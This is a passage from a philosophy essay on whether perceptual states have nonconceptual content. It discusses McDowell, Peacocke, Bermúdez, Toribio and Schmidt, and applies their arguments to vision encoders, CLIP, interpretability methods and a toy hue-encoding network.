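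Bill Brewer adds that a thinker must be able to recognise her reasons as reasons. If her experience had nonconceptual content, he argues, she could do this only indirectly, by thinking that she is in a state of a certain type, that any state of this type is a reason to believe, say, that a tile is square, and that she therefore has a reason to believe it. Few people reason like this about what they see, and the description of the state would be extremely complicated.

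Peacocke agrees that the roundabout route would be unacceptable, but denies that his view requires it. The woman can ask herself, "Is something's looking that way a reason for judging that it's square?" Her phrase "that way" expresses a concept, but it refers to a way of perceiving a shape, which need not be a concept any more than the tile is. She can answer using her ordinary ability to judge shapes by looking. She needn't know the philosophical explanation of why the step from experience to judgement is a good one, just as people can reason logically without knowing why their inferences are valid.

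This seems a good reply to the claim that only conceptual content is open to scrutiny. McDowell can still say that "that way" expresses a concept that was already part of the experience, so the dispute depends partly on demonstrative concepts. But even some conceptualists don't accept the argument from reasons. Byrne defends conceptualism but finds both McDowell's and Brewer's versions of the argument faulty. *Perceptual reasons* suggests that an opponent could accept Brewer's premises and still reject his conclusion. McDowell has also changed his position. According to *Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience* (2019), which favors his earlier view, he no longer thinks the content of experience is propositional. On his new view, it is still conceptual but less like the content of a belief.

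The argument concerns justification, so it applies to a network only if the network's activations give someone a reason to believe something. Heck points out that conceptualists who argue from justification can allow subpersonal states to have nonconceptual content, because they care about the states that serve as a person's reasons. A vision encoder's activations might therefore be nonconceptual even if McDowell is right about people.

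### An argument from causal role

A different argument for conceptualism applies more easily to networks because it doesn't involve justification. *The Psychofunctionalist Argument Against Nonconceptualism* defends state conceptualism about conscious visual experience. It relies on Melvyn Goodale and David Milner's theory that people have two visual systems. One guides movements such as reaching and grasping, without producing conscious experience. The other produces conscious experience, which affects our actions mostly through our judgements and plans. Part of the evidence comes from DF, a patient with brain damage who cannot consciously see the orientation of a slot but turns her hand correctly to post a card through it.

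The second premise is that a state is a visual experience because of its causal role, as described by our best psychological theory. If the characteristic effect of seeing a red triangle is the judgement that there is a red triangle, then a creature that cannot make this judgement cannot be in a state with that role. Making the judgement requires the concepts *red* and *triangle*, so having the experience requires them too.

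The weak point is the idea that a state requires whatever its effects require. The paper illustrates this with a toy theory in which pain causes anxiety and anxiety causes upset stomachs. On this theory, a creature without a stomach could not feel pain. The paper concedes that this result may be implausible and discusses how a functionalist could try to avoid it.

The argument is about conscious vision and is neutral about unconscious visual states. But we can adapt it to a vision-language model in which the encoder's activations only help a language model answer questions. If the answers express judgements, and the activations' role is to produce those judgements, a system without the relevant concepts could not have states with that role.

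This is probably the best case for treating an encoder's activations as concept-dependent, but it implies that their concept-dependence is determined by the system that uses them. Engineers often train an encoder first and connect it to a language model later, and they might use a copy of it to steer a robot. Given the same photograph, both copies would produce the same activations, but only those in the vision-language model would require concepts. A functionalist can accept this, since the two sets of activations have different effects. But then examining the encoder alone can't tell us whether its activations are concept-dependent.

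### Three standards for one feature

Whether an encoder has any concepts of its own depends on what it takes to have one. Byrne lists seven definitions of "concept", including an ability to identify things, a body of information and a part of a thought, and remarks that the word lets theorists talk past one another in endless ways. To see how much the definition matters, suppose an encoder has a direction in its activation space along which photographs of striped things, such as zebras and deckchairs, score high and other photographs score low.

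On the most permissive standard, having the concept *striped* requires only the ability to tell striped things from other things. If a threshold on this direction sorts 97 of 100 new photographs correctly, the feature seems to meet that standard. But as with any probe, the researchers are doing the sorting unless a later part of the system responds to the direction. If the encoder is part of a classifier that uses the direction to recognise zebras, the system itself tells striped things from others. However, a coin-operated machine can also tell real coins from fakes, and few people would say it has the concept of a coin.

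A second standard requires the system to use *striped* in many combinations, as Evans's generality constraint does. Take a photograph of a striped cup beside a plain bowl, and another of a plain cup beside a striped bowl. Suppose the encoder represents each whole photograph by adding up one vector for each thing and pattern in it. The sum is the same both times:

*striped + plain + cup + bowl*

This embedding does not determine which object has the stripes. The encoder could avoid the problem by having a separate direction for each pair, such as "striped cup" and "striped bowl". But for 100 patterns and 100 kinds of object, it would need 10,000 directions instead of 200, and it would not be reusing one direction for *striped* across different objects.

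The patch embeddings might do better, because if patches on the cup carry both *striped* and *cup*, the *striped* direction can combine with many others. Researchers could test this by fitting a probe to photographs without any striped fish and then trying it on photographs of striped fish. Even if the probe succeeded, the encoder would meet only part of the standard. Someone with the concept can also think that a cup is not striped, or wonder how it would look if it were, whereas an encoder on its own can only respond to the photograph it is given.

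The strictest standard requires a thinker to be able to justify calling something striped. Byrne traces the underlying view of belief to Wilfrid Sellars. The encoder clearly fails this standard because it produces only vectors. A vision-language model might answer, "The shirt is striped because light and dark bands alternate across it." But it might have learned to say this from text about stripes, and the answer might not reflect why it called this shirt striped. Researchers could check by weakening the striped direction. If the model then stopped both mentioning bands and calling the shirt striped, this would be some evidence that its stated reason is connected to its actual one.

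Byrne thinks this is too much to ask even of people and animals, because a believer may be unable to justify a belief, or to say anything at all. He notes that McDowell, in the passage Byrne quotes, requires only that a believer be answerable to criticism, which doesn't require being able to reply to it. Even this weaker condition is hard to apply to an encoder. Engineers can correct its mistakes by training it further, but the encoder has no way to take a criticism into account.

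Given the same activations, the striped feature is therefore a concept by the first standard, at best a partial one by the second, and not a concept by the third.

### What machine learning calls a concept

When machine-learning researchers say that a network has learned a concept, they usually mean that it has a direction in activation space, or some other learned feature, that matches a category people use. This usage is close to the first standard. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) reviews the main ways of finding such features.

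In one method, testing with concept activation vectors, a researcher chooses a set of photographs of, for example, striped things, and a set of random photographs for comparison. A linear probe learns to separate the activations for the two sets, and its weights become the concept's vector, *v*. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the researcher checks, for each zebra photograph, whether moving its activations slightly in the direction of *v* raises the network's score for "zebra". The result is the proportion of photographs for which it does. Been Kim and colleagues, who introduced the method, found that one network relied on the colour red to classify fire engines.

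Räz's main criticism is that the method depends on the researcher's examples. If the basketballs are the only orange things in the photographs used to find the vector for *basketball*, the vector might represent *orange* instead. Adding pumpkins to the comparison set would rule out *orange* but leave other possibilities, such as *ball* or *thing with black lines*, because no finite set of examples fits only one concept. Räz suggests combining several methods and testing them on artificial images whose parts have known labels.

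Another method, network dissection, compares the part of a photograph that most activates a unit with the part that shows a labelled object. It scores the match by dividing the area where the two regions overlap by the total area they cover. David Bau and colleagues found units that matched aeroplanes in a network trained only to classify scenes, such as airfields and hangars. Räz takes findings like this as evidence that networks learn relations between concepts, and not just how to sort examples.

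Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, is more sceptical. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching a concept if the overlap measure reached 0.04. If the unit's region and the aeroplane each cover 2,000 pixels, they need to share only about 154 pixels to count as a match. The best examples shown reached about 0.3, which would require about 923 shared pixels. In one network, as many as 37 units matched *aeroplane*.

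Freiesleben proposes that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies, and if removing or altering it changes the network's performance as losing or altering the concept would. Single units often fail the second condition. In a follow-up study by Bau's group, removing units that matched a concept reduced accuracy on the affected class by only about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one case. This is good evidence against the idea that each unit stores one concept, but much weaker evidence that the network lacks the concept, because the other 36 aeroplane units may be able to do the same job.

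In later work, researchers look for directions instead of single units, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector by adding a few directions from a very long list. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature that researchers at Anthropic found this way in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and only that bridge produces its strongest responses. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in answer to unrelated questions.

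The feature seems to meet both of Freiesleben's conditions. Beckmann and Queloz call this conceptual understanding, because the model uses a single representation for many descriptions and images of one thing. They acknowledge that sparse autoencoders can split one feature into several or pick up statistical artefacts. Even if the feature is genuine, their standard is less demanding than Evans's. Grouping everything connected with the bridge under one feature doesn't by itself enable a model to think that the bridge is closed and the tunnel is open.

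This use of "concept" also changes the meaning of "nonconceptual". Räz says that some activations have non-conceptual content because they correspond to no concept that people can understand. Nonconceptualists in philosophy care instead about whether the network has the concept. An activation that represents stripes might be nonconceptual in their sense even though researchers have the concept *striped*. Freiesleben, however, thinks that networks learn both human and non-human concepts. For example, some classifiers rely on fine textures that predict the right answer but that people do not use. If these count as concepts, people's inability to name them is no evidence that the network's content is nonconceptual.

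### Concepts as labels in working memory

In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Nicholas Shea (2021) argues that human concepts connect two kinds of computation, which a matching feature might not do. In content-specific computation, a system learns which outputs go with which inputs. A network that has learned to call some images "train" and others "cherry" has learned little about what to do with a picture of a lamp. In computation that is not content-specific, the system applies one principle whatever the content. For example, someone who knows that all Fs are Gs, and that this is an F, can conclude that it is a G without knowing anything else about Fs.

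His later book, *Concepts at the Interface*, describes a concept as "a working memory label". A thinker can combine and rearrange such labels without recalling everything she knows about the things they stand for, but she can also use each label to access that information. Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, gives the example of deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door. The thinker can use the label *lavender* in an abstract inference, such as "lavender is a purple plant, so some plants are purple". She can also use it to recall the plant's scent and appearance, which helps her imagine how it would look and smell there.

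If Shea is right, the direction for "striped" in an encoder is more like the information that a concept gives access to, and is not itself a concept. An isolated encoder has no separate label that it could retain while the picture changes or use without a picture.

Fisher argues that large language models don't have concepts in this sense either, because they have no senses and nothing equivalent to long-term memory. The point about senses applies less to models that also process images. The point about memory is doubtful, because Freiesleben cites evidence that language models store facts largely in their middle layers, and many systems now keep notes between conversations. A better objection is that in many vision-language models the image encoder receives no signals from the language model, so the language model can't use the word "lavender" to make the encoder produce the activations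 it would have for lavender by the door. A system that can generate an image and then examine it comes closer to what Shea describes.

Recent discussions increasingly treat models as unlike any thinker we know. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk, proposes using tests developed for animals, infants and people with brain injuries. It suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may reveal something essential about what we mean by "concept". Beckmann and Queloz likewise conclude that researchers should stop asking for a yes-or-no answer and develop ideas that fit the models. This is reasonable advice about understanding in general, but state nonconceptualism is a claim about whether a system needs particular concepts, so anyone who tests it still has to choose a standard.

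### Training with and without words

The conceptualist's best candidate among encoders may be one that learned from language, such as CLIP. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, after training it on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors of the same length. Each training step compares every image in a large batch with every caption and adjusts the encoders to make the vectors of the true pairs the most similar.

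Suppose a photograph of a zebra has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.27 and 0.25 to two others. CLIP divides these numbers by a small constant, say 0.01, and turns the results into probabilities:

*e*³⁰ / (*e*³⁰ + *e*²⁷ + *e*²⁵) ≈ 0.95

The network therefore gives the right caption a probability of 95 per cent. If the second caption's similarity rose to 0.30, the probability would fall to about 50 per cent, and training would adjust both encoders to separate the two captions again.

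Image-only encoders learn from images without captions. DINOv2 uses two copies of a network, called the student and the teacher. The student receives one part of a photograph and learns to produce an output similar to the teacher's output for another part. It also learns to predict the teacher's output for patches hidden from it. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. MAE, a simpler design, hides most of a photograph's patches and learns to fill in the missing pixels.

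Image encoders can learn features that match human categories without training on captions. The DINOv2 paper reports that a linear probe could sort photographs into a thousand labelled categories about as accurately from DINOv2's embeddings as from those of the best caption-trained encoders. If being able to tell Fs from non-Fs is enough for having the concept F, both kinds of encoder have many concepts. But the comparison isn't a pure test of learning without human concepts, because DINOv2's developers selected many of its training photographs for their similarity to images in labelled collections.

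Training on captions brings CLIP's image vector for a striped shirt close to its text vector for "a striped shirt". If the image vector were closer to the text vector for "a plain shirt", that would be an error under the training objective. On theories that tie content to function, this is a reason to say that the image vector represents the shirt as striped and doesn't merely correlate with the word. A person can believe that a shirt is striped, so the vector may well have the same content as a belief.

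But this doesn't show that CLIP needs the concept *striped* to be in that state, or that it has the concept by either of the stricter standards. The training objective does little to train CLIP to combine features correctly. If a batch contains only one photograph of a cup and a bowl, CLIP can match it to its caption without representing which one is striped. Researchers could change this by adding captions that describe the other object as striped.

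CLIP can also fail to distinguish a word from the thing it stands for. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI put a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Someone with the concept *iPod* knows that the word is not a music player. CLIP's training encouraged similar vectors for the word and the device, since either might appear in a photograph whose caption mentions an iPod.

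Words might still influence which categories an encoder learns. Räz describes research by Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues, who found that languages divide up the colours almost as efficiently as their number of colour words allows. If captions influence an encoder's categories, one trained on captions in a language with a single word for green and blue should separate these colours less sharply than one trained on English captions. An image-only encoder trained on the same photographs would provide a baseline. But even a clear difference would show only that words helped cause the encoder's states, not that the states require concepts.

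The same caution applies when researchers connect an encoder to a language model, even if they can decode words from the vectors that pass between the two. A more informative experiment would connect identical language models to CLIP and to DINOv2, and give both systems the same small amount of training on captions. Researchers could then ask both systems about new combinations, such as which of two objects would be striped if they swapped patterns. If the systems did equally well, the ability to use *striped* in thought would probably come from the language model, and the captions in CLIP's training would have contributed little.

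## Does lacking the concepts show that the content is of another kind?

A conceptualist can concede that the hue unit represents a hue that its network has no concept of, and still deny that this content differs in kind from the content of a belief. This position fails if the state claim implies the content claim. Many arguments for nonconceptual content rely on this implication without defence.

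### The missing premise

Applied to colour, the usual reasoning goes like this:

1. A person can have an experience that represents an exact shade of red without having a concept of that shade.
2. So a person can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts needed to specify its content.
3. Nobody can have a belief without having the concepts needed to specify its content.
4. So perceptions have a different kind of content from beliefs.

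Steps 2 and 3 are about what a person needs in order to perceive or believe something, whereas step 4 is about what she perceives or believes. If a library lets anyone read a book at a desk but requires a card to take it home, that doesn't show that the library has two kinds of books.

The Russellian model provides a counterexample. Suppose a novice sees a patch of the exact shade, and a colour expert believes that the patch has that shade. Only the expert has the concept of that shade, but both states have the same content, which consists of the patch and its shade. Steps 1 to 3 are then true, but step 4 is false.

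According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Byrne, Crowther and Speaks have criticised nonconceptualists for overlooking this gap. Heck, who defends the content view, agrees that the premise about shades establishes only the state view. Heck also remarked that a thousand words would hardly begin to describe how the world looks at a given moment. Speaks replies that this shows at most that perception contains more information than a belief, not a different kind of information. He thinks a good argument for the content view would have to show separately that perceptions have, for example, Russellian contents and that thoughts have Fregean ones. Neither step depends on which concepts the perceiver lacks.

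We could make the inference valid by adding the premise that a state which doesn't require the relevant concepts has a different kind of content from one that does. This can seem obvious to someone who thinks beliefs have Fregean contents. *Relativizing the Opposition between Content and State Nonconceptualism* (de Sá Pereira 2015) quotes Bermúdez, who finds it mysterious how a perceiver could stand in a relation to a complex of concepts when she possesses none of them. But this is a reason to deny that perceptions have Fregean contents, and someone who follows Russell or Stalnaker can agree and say that beliefs don't have them either.

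Even if the added premise were true, the state view and the content view would be different claims. Sanhueza Rodríguez points out that a state nonconceptualist could accept that the state view implies the content view. But the implication would matter a great deal for networks, because it is much easier to show that a network lacks a concept than to find out what kind of content its activations have.

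Bermúdez, Toribio and Schmidt have each tried to show that if a subject can be in a state without having the relevant concepts, the state's content is of another kind. All three were writing about living perceivers, so applying their arguments to networks goes beyond what they proposed.

### Bermúdez and the need for an explanation

Bermúdez (2007) asks why beliefs should require concepts when perceptions do not. He thinks the natural answer is that they have different kinds of content, which also determine what a thinker can infer from them. Someone who says that all content is of one kind needs another answer.

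The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Bermúdez co-wrote, considers two alternatives. The first is that a belief's functional role, meaning what it does in a person's mind, depends on her concepts, while a perception's does not. The entry objects that this largely restates the difference, because it doesn't explain why only one of the roles depends on concepts. The second is that perceptions have a phenomenal character, meaning that there is something it is like to have them. But it is unclear why that would free a state from needing concepts. The early visual states that register zero-crossings also count against this suggestion, because they seem to need no concepts even though nobody is conscious of them.

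Sanhueza Rodríguez replies that the content view faces the same question. If beliefs have contents made of concepts, that explains why believing requires concepts, but the content view must still explain why perceptions have contents made of something else. Its defender might answer that perceptual systems respond to the environment before any thinking begins. A defender of the state view could give the same answer without mentioning kinds of content.

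A network's architecture and order of training can explain why some of its states need no concepts, whatever kind of content those states have. Engineers could train the hue unit to track exact hue before adding any words, and removing the words later would leave its activations unchanged. Similarly, an encoder trained on images alone can produce the same activations before and after engineers connect it to a language model.

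This seems to be more than a restatement of the difference between the states, because the wiring supports predictions that the state claim does not. Suppose engineers add a connection from the words back to the hidden unit that pulls the activation a fifth of the way towards the middle of the chosen word's range. A patch with a hue of 10 degrees first produces an activation of about 0.028 and the word "red", whose range is centred on 30 degrees. The feedback then raises the activation to about 0.039, the value for a hue of 14 degrees. Someone who knows the wiring can predict this error, but knowing only that the state requires no concepts is not enough.

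Toribio argues against Raftopoulos, in *Nonconceptualism and the Cognitive Impenetrability of Early Vision*, that whether a state is nonconceptual doesn't depend on what causes it. In the altered network, which has feedback, the word "red" helps cause the activation of 0.039. But the original network, without feedback, would produce the same activation for a patch of 14 degrees, and so would a network with no words at all. The state therefore still doesn't require the word. The simpler network's wiring explains how something could be in this state without the concept, and the state claim says only that this is possible.

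However, the wiring explains only half of what Bermúdez asks about. He also wants to know why beliefs do require concepts, and nothing about the hue unit explains that. Perhaps we should count a state as a belief about a hue only if the system can combine it with other information to reach new conclusions, and this ability is a large part of having the concept. Bermúdez's complaint is more serious here, because he could say that we have only described the role of belief again, and that a belief supports these conclusions because of its content.

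A network's weights produce its inferences, and we can then attribute structured contents to make sense of their pattern, as Heck does for people's beliefs. We may describe the network's reasoning and perception well by saying that they differ in content. But Bermúdez needs this difference to be the only explanation, and for the hue unit it isn't even the most obvious one. His argument gives no reason to go beyond the state claim about that unit and say that it has a special kind of content.

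### Toribio and how things seem to the creature

Toribio (2008) assumes, as most nonconceptualists do, that a description of a state's content should be as faithful as possible to how the creature apprehends the world. She adds that this depends on the creature's cognitive capacities. She concludes that we can't properly attribute conceptual contents to a creature without conceptual capacities, and that if a creature can perceive without concepts, its perceptions must have contents of another kind.

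Someone could try to avoid this conclusion by adopting Russellian contents or sets of possible worlds, which contain no concepts and which beliefs might have too. Toribio thinks that these are too coarse. De Sá Pereira explains her argument with the example of Tybalt, who believes that Romeo loves Juliet but denies that Montague's son does, because he does not know that Romeo is Montague's son. On the Russellian model, Tybalt believes and denies the same content, which makes him look irrational. Something similar can happen in perception when a person sees an object both directly and in a mirror without realising that it is the same object. Toribio concludes that contents must include ways of apprehending things. In a creature without concepts, these ways cannot be concepts.

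Laura Duhau replies that the two ways need not be part of the content. According to de Sá Pereira, her account follows Jerry Fodor, who distinguishes mental representations by their form. Tybalt has two mental symbols for one man, as a filing system might have two folders for one customer. He accepts a mental sentence that contains one symbol and rejects the corresponding sentence that contains the other, though both sentences have the same content.

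De Sá Pereira objects that people are not aware of the form of their mental representations, whereas the puzzle about Tybalt concerns what Tybalt is aware of. De Sá Pereira thinks that to explain how Tybalt could overlook that Romeo is Montague's son, we have to say that Tybalt consciously represents different identifying features of Romeo. This objection isn't decisive even for people, since someone can fail to notice something because of a fact about her own mind that she doesn't know. But de Sá Pereira is right that we can't tell from a difference in symbols alone how Romeo seems to Tybalt on the two occasions.

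That objection has little force for an unconscious network, and Duhau's reply works well there. Suppose a system views paint with a hue of 10 degrees through two cameras. It encodes the hue from the first camera as a single number and the hue from the second as a sine and a cosine. Someone shows it the paint through the first camera and tells it that all paint of this colour came from a certain factory. If nothing connects the two codes, the system can't name the factory when it sees the paint through the second camera. Both codes represent the same hue, and the missing connection fully explains the failure, so we don't need to posit two contents.

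Toribio's first assumption also may not apply to a network at all. If apprehending the world means being conscious of it, then presumably the hue network apprehends nothing. Her rule would then give us no way to specify the content of its activations, and it wouldn't show that they have content of a special kind.

We could replace Toribio's phrase with "as the system uses it", so that a description of content should be as faithful as possible to how the system uses the state. Her paper on compositionality and iconicity offers some support for this. In it, she argues that if we attribute content in order to explain behaviour, the structure of a representation can be evidence about the kind of content it has. She calls the failure to see this the "state/content error error". She discusses, among other cases, Heck's example of a cognitive map, the mental representation a person uses to find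 their way around a city. The person can act on the map and form beliefs from it, but a map has no negation and no single correct division into meaningful parts. Heck thinks perceptions are like maps in these respects and so have a different kind of content from beliefs.

The substitute phrase creates a problem for the argument in the case of the hue network. Now that engineers have removed the output for exact hue, the network uses the activation only to choose a word. If we go by its answers alone, an activation of 0.028 represents a hue between 0 and 60 degrees, because the network gives the same answer for every hue in that range. The concept needed to specify that content is *red*, which the network has if using a word reliably is enough. The argument's premise that the network lacks the relevant concept is then false.

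We can recover the exact hue by also considering camera errors, since the exact hue explains which errors change the word. But we don't need a content with separate parts for the patch and its colour to explain this pattern, because the network can't deny that the patch has this hue or think of anything else as having it. If beliefs have structured contents, then the network's content does differ in kind from theirs.

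But this difference doesn't come from the missing concept. With 360 words instead of six, the network would have a concept of a 10-degree hue, at least by the standard of reliable use. It would still use the hidden unit in much the same way, to choose the word with the highest score, so the activation's content would have no more structure than before. Toribio's argument, revised in this way, can therefore support the content view only because of how the network uses its activation, and premise 1, about lacking a concept, adds nothing to that support.

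### Schmidt and the purposes of attributing content

Eva Schmidt's 2015 book *Modest Nonconceptualism* defends the missing premise. Cunningham, in *Eva Schmidt’s Modest Nonconceptualism*, states Schmidt's principle as the claim that a state is conceptual if and only if concepts make up its content. If that is right, state nonconceptualism and content nonconceptualism imply each other.

Schmidt defines conceptual states by the concepts a person has to exercise, not just possess, to be in them. This is because possessing a concept might be only a background condition for having an experience. *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough* compares this to opening a German bank account, which requires an address. We learn little from that requirement about what a bank account is or what is in it.

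She next asks what philosophers want from an account of perceptual content. According to the Brains Blog's *Yes, We Can*, they want it to explain how experience can justify beliefs, how thoughts can be about the world at all, and how the world seems to a perceiver.

The post concentrates on justification. Dagmar believes that this cat is orange and that cats are animals, and infers that some animals are orange. Her inference is good partly because she exercises the concept *cat* in both of her starting beliefs. The contents we attribute to her should therefore reflect which concepts she exercises and how she combines them, or we will make mistakes about what she is justified in believing. For example, Mary Jane believes that her neighbour is Peter Parker and that Spider-Man is a superhero, but she doesn't know that Peter Parker is Spider-Man. If the contents of her beliefs included only the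 man himself, we might wrongly conclude that she has good reason to think her neighbour is a superhero. Schmidt concludes that states in which we exercise concepts have Fregean contents.

If having an experience doesn't involve exercising the relevant concepts, this reason for attributing Fregean contents disappears. Schmidt thinks we should then be guided by how things seem to the perceiver, who experiences herself as located in the middle of the world she perceives. Scenario content captures this best, in her view. (Her nonconceptualism is "modest" partly because she allows that some experiences also have concepts in their contents. A person might need the concept *yarrow* to see a plant as yarrow, for example.)

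Losing one reason to attribute Fregean contents to experience doesn't show that experience lacks them, so the argument depends heavily on introspection. Schmidt says that when she attends to her experience, she notices the properties of things around her but no ways of presenting them. Cunningham suggests that a conceptualist could accept this and say that Fregean senses are transparent, so that we notice only what they present. This reply seems reasonable, because people thinking about Romeo don't usually notice a way of thinking about him either, and Schmidt doesn't conclude from this that thoughts lack Fregean contents.

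The hue network easily meets Schmidt's condition for a nonconceptual state. Its hidden unit responds before the network scores any words, so the network exercises no concepts in producing the activation. The three purposes are harder to apply. One of them, capturing how things seem to the perceiver, doesn't apply if the network has no experiences. On Schmidt's account it has none, since The Brains Blog's *Introducing Modest Nonconceptualism* says that experience requires representations that can affect a central system for guiding action. Yet that was the purpose that favoured scenario content, which would suit the hue unit badly anyway because the unit represents nothing about where the patch is.

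Considerations about justified belief don't apply either, since the hue network has no beliefs. A person might come to believe from its answer that the patch is red, but whether her belief is justified depends on how reliable the network is and what she knows about its reliability. She doesn't need to know that it has a hidden unit.

The remaining purpose applies to the hue network only in a reduced form. Schmidt holds that thought about the world requires conscious experience of it, which rules out the network. But the fact that the hidden unit tracks the patch's hue still partly explains why the answer "red" is about the patch's colour. This explanation requires only that the unit represents the hue. A person could believe that the patch has this hue, so unless we already assume that beliefs have Fregean contents, Schmidt's argument gives us only the state claim about the hue network.

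The argument works better for a vision-language model that can reason. Suppose the model has read about Peter Parker and Spider-Man but has never connected them. To predict which conclusions it will draw, we have to keep its information about the two apart, even if we don't think any of its conclusions are justified. For the encoder's activations, we may only need to say which colours and shapes they represent. The model would then have states with two kinds of content, for roughly Schmidt's reasons. Duhau could answer, as before, that the model has two symbols for one man and that a single kind of content is enough.

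### One state, several contents

De Sá Pereira thinks this dispute continues because both sides assume that each state has only one real content. On his view, contents are tools for classifying mental states, much as pounds are for classifying weights. We can use different tools for different purposes, so an experience has no single real content.

De Sá Pereira agrees with Toribio that we need ways of apprehending things to explain how someone can see the same object twice without realising it is the same one. For this purpose, he attributes contents made of nonconceptual ways of perceiving, which makes the content view true. But we also want to explain how people can perceive the same thing from different positions or in different light. A child and her caregiver see a colour on the page of a book from different angles, yet they can communicate about it because both represent that colour.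 To explain this, he prefers Russellian contents or sets of possible worlds. Beliefs can have these contents too, so in this case only the state view is true.

This may seem to make the choice of content arbitrary. Bermúdez denies that attributing content is solely a matter of theoretical convenience, and Heck argues for a similar conclusion. We could label every belief with an ordinal number (first, second, third and so on), but we couldn't tell from the numbers why someone who believes two things also tends to believe their conjunction. Structured contents make such patterns easy to state and suggest an explanation. This is a good argument against treating all classifications as equally good, but it is less effective against de Sá Pereira's pluralism, because different patterns might require different contents.

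The two ways of encoding hue provide a test. Suppose two networks each estimate the average hue of two patches, one at 359 degrees and the other at 1 degree. A network that encodes hue as a single number averages 0.997 and 0.003 and gets 0.5, which is 180 degrees, on the opposite side of the colour circle. A network that averages sines and cosines gets 0 degrees, which is pure red.

We should say that the two networks represent the same hues, since this explains how they can agree about each patch separately. We need a finer distinction to explain why they disagree about the average. De Sá Pereira could explain the disagreement by saying that one network represents hues as points on a line and the other as points on a circle, and that these are nonconceptual ways of representing the same property. Duhau could say that the networks have the same content in two different codes.

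Duhau's description seems better here. Any account of how the networks calculate the average already includes the codes, and once we have described them, the extra contents explain nothing further. The two activations for a patch of 1 degree are also correct under the same conditions. As a Fregean might point out, Lois Lane's beliefs about Superman and Clark Kent are true under the same conditions too, yet we distinguish their contents to make sense of her as a rational person who has missed something. Neither of these networks can reason about whether its two patches are similar, so neither has a rational point of view for the extra contents to capture.

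## Fineness of grain: can concepts match a continuous activation space?

Even the state claim depends on the premise that people perceive shades for which they have no concepts. Evans defended it by asking whether we really understand the proposal that we have a colour concept for every shade we can tell apart. Peacocke extends the point to shape, texture and sound. Someone without absolute pitch still hears a note at an exact pitch, and can tell it from many others when comparing them. According to Peacocke, nobody in the debate denies that experience is this specific, and the disagreement is about whether concepts could account for it.

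*Color-consciousness conceptualism* (Mandik 2011) addresses Evans's question with numbers. People can distinguish about ten million colours, while English has eleven basic colour words. But people have more colour concepts than basic colour words because they can combine concepts, for example by thinking of a shade as redder than orange but more orange than blood. The six-character codes that web designers use can specify 256³, or about 16.8 million, colours, which is more than people can distinguish.

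There are enough possible concepts, but a conceptualist needs ones that people actually apply to what they see, and few people can look at a wall and come up with its colour code. Combining concepts also requires some colour concepts to start with. Chuard objects that a perceiver might lack even basic ones, and Mandik replies that Chuard merely asserts this.

### "That shade"

McDowell replies that Evans overlooked demonstrative concepts. A woman looking at a paint sample can think of its colour as "that shade", and her concept is then exactly as specific as the sample's appearance. She doesn't need a stock of ten million colour concepts, because she can use the same phrase for whichever shade she is looking at. If she then judges that the sample is red, she moves from a more specific concept to a less specific one.

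Peacocke objects that "that shade" includes the general concept *shade*, which a perceiver might lack. Two people might also see a shape in the same way, although one thinks of it as "that rectangle" and the other as "that straight-sided figure". If these concepts were part of what they saw, their experiences should differ. The conceptualist could use a bare "that" instead, since someone looking at a vase can think "That is beautiful" about its colour alone. But Peacocke thinks this thought is about the colour because of the way the person perceives it, so the concept depends on the perceptual content it was meant to replace.

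Most of the debate has been about memory. McDowell says that "that shade" expresses a real concept only if the thinker can still use it, at least briefly, once the sample is gone. Otherwise her thought would not be distinct enough from what makes it true. Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, compares this to Wittgenstein's example of a man who says "I know how tall I am" and puts his hand on his head to prove it.

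Kelly isn't convinced by this reasoning, but he accepts the requirement, which he calls the re-identification condition, because of a different case. In this case, someone can consistently tell a triangle from a square when she sees them together. She is then shown the triangle ten times. Five times she says it is the shape that was on her left before, and five times she says it isn't. Kelly thinks we would have to conclude that she lacks the concept she tried to express with "that shape".

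He then changes the shapes to two similar greens. A person might reliably tell them apart side by side but have to guess which one she is seeing when shown only one. She sees the exact shade, but by the re-identification condition she has no demonstrative concept of it. Such a person need only be possible for Kelly's argument to work, because McDowell and Brewer hold that experience must be conceptual.

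Diana Raffman had already made an empirical version of the argument. As Mandik reports, people can distinguish some pairs of colours when they see them together but not when they see them one after the other.

Mandik questions whether the two colours look different when people see them separately. Perhaps each just looks light blue, and the difference appears only when they are side by side. Surroundings have large effects on how a colour looks, which makes this suggestion more plausible. Mandik acknowledges that an experiment that controlled for those effects would challenge this simple version, and then refines it.

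Chuard (2006), in *Demonstrative concepts without reidentification*, argues that no version of the re-identification condition is necessary for having a demonstrative concept. In one of his cases, a woman has lost all memory of her own past but kept her general knowledge. She can't say whether a triangle is the shape she saw a minute ago, but she can still identify it as a triangle. This is a good counterexample for the concept *triangle*, but a weaker one for "that shade", because she has no general knowledge by which to identify the shade once the sample is gone.

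Brewer has suggested revising the condition. This seems to be the conceptualist's best option since, as Kelly himself points out, a person who is still looking at a colour can already think that it is darker than a McIntosh apple and lighter than a Burgundy wine.

Weakening the condition doesn't help with Heck's objection that seeing comes before demonstrating. The woman can think "that shade" because she sees the shade, so her seeing it can't consist in her having the concept. Brewer replies that this would follow only if the experience caused the concept. On his view, having the experience just is entertaining a content that includes "that shade". This reply is coherent but harder to apply to illusions. Heck imagines someone who seems to see a shade that nothing has ever had. It is unclear what "that shade" could refer to in this case, although other conceptualists have offered an answer.

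The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if all these replies succeed, they only answer an objection to conceptualism and give no reason to think conceptualism is true.

### How many hues can one unit represent?

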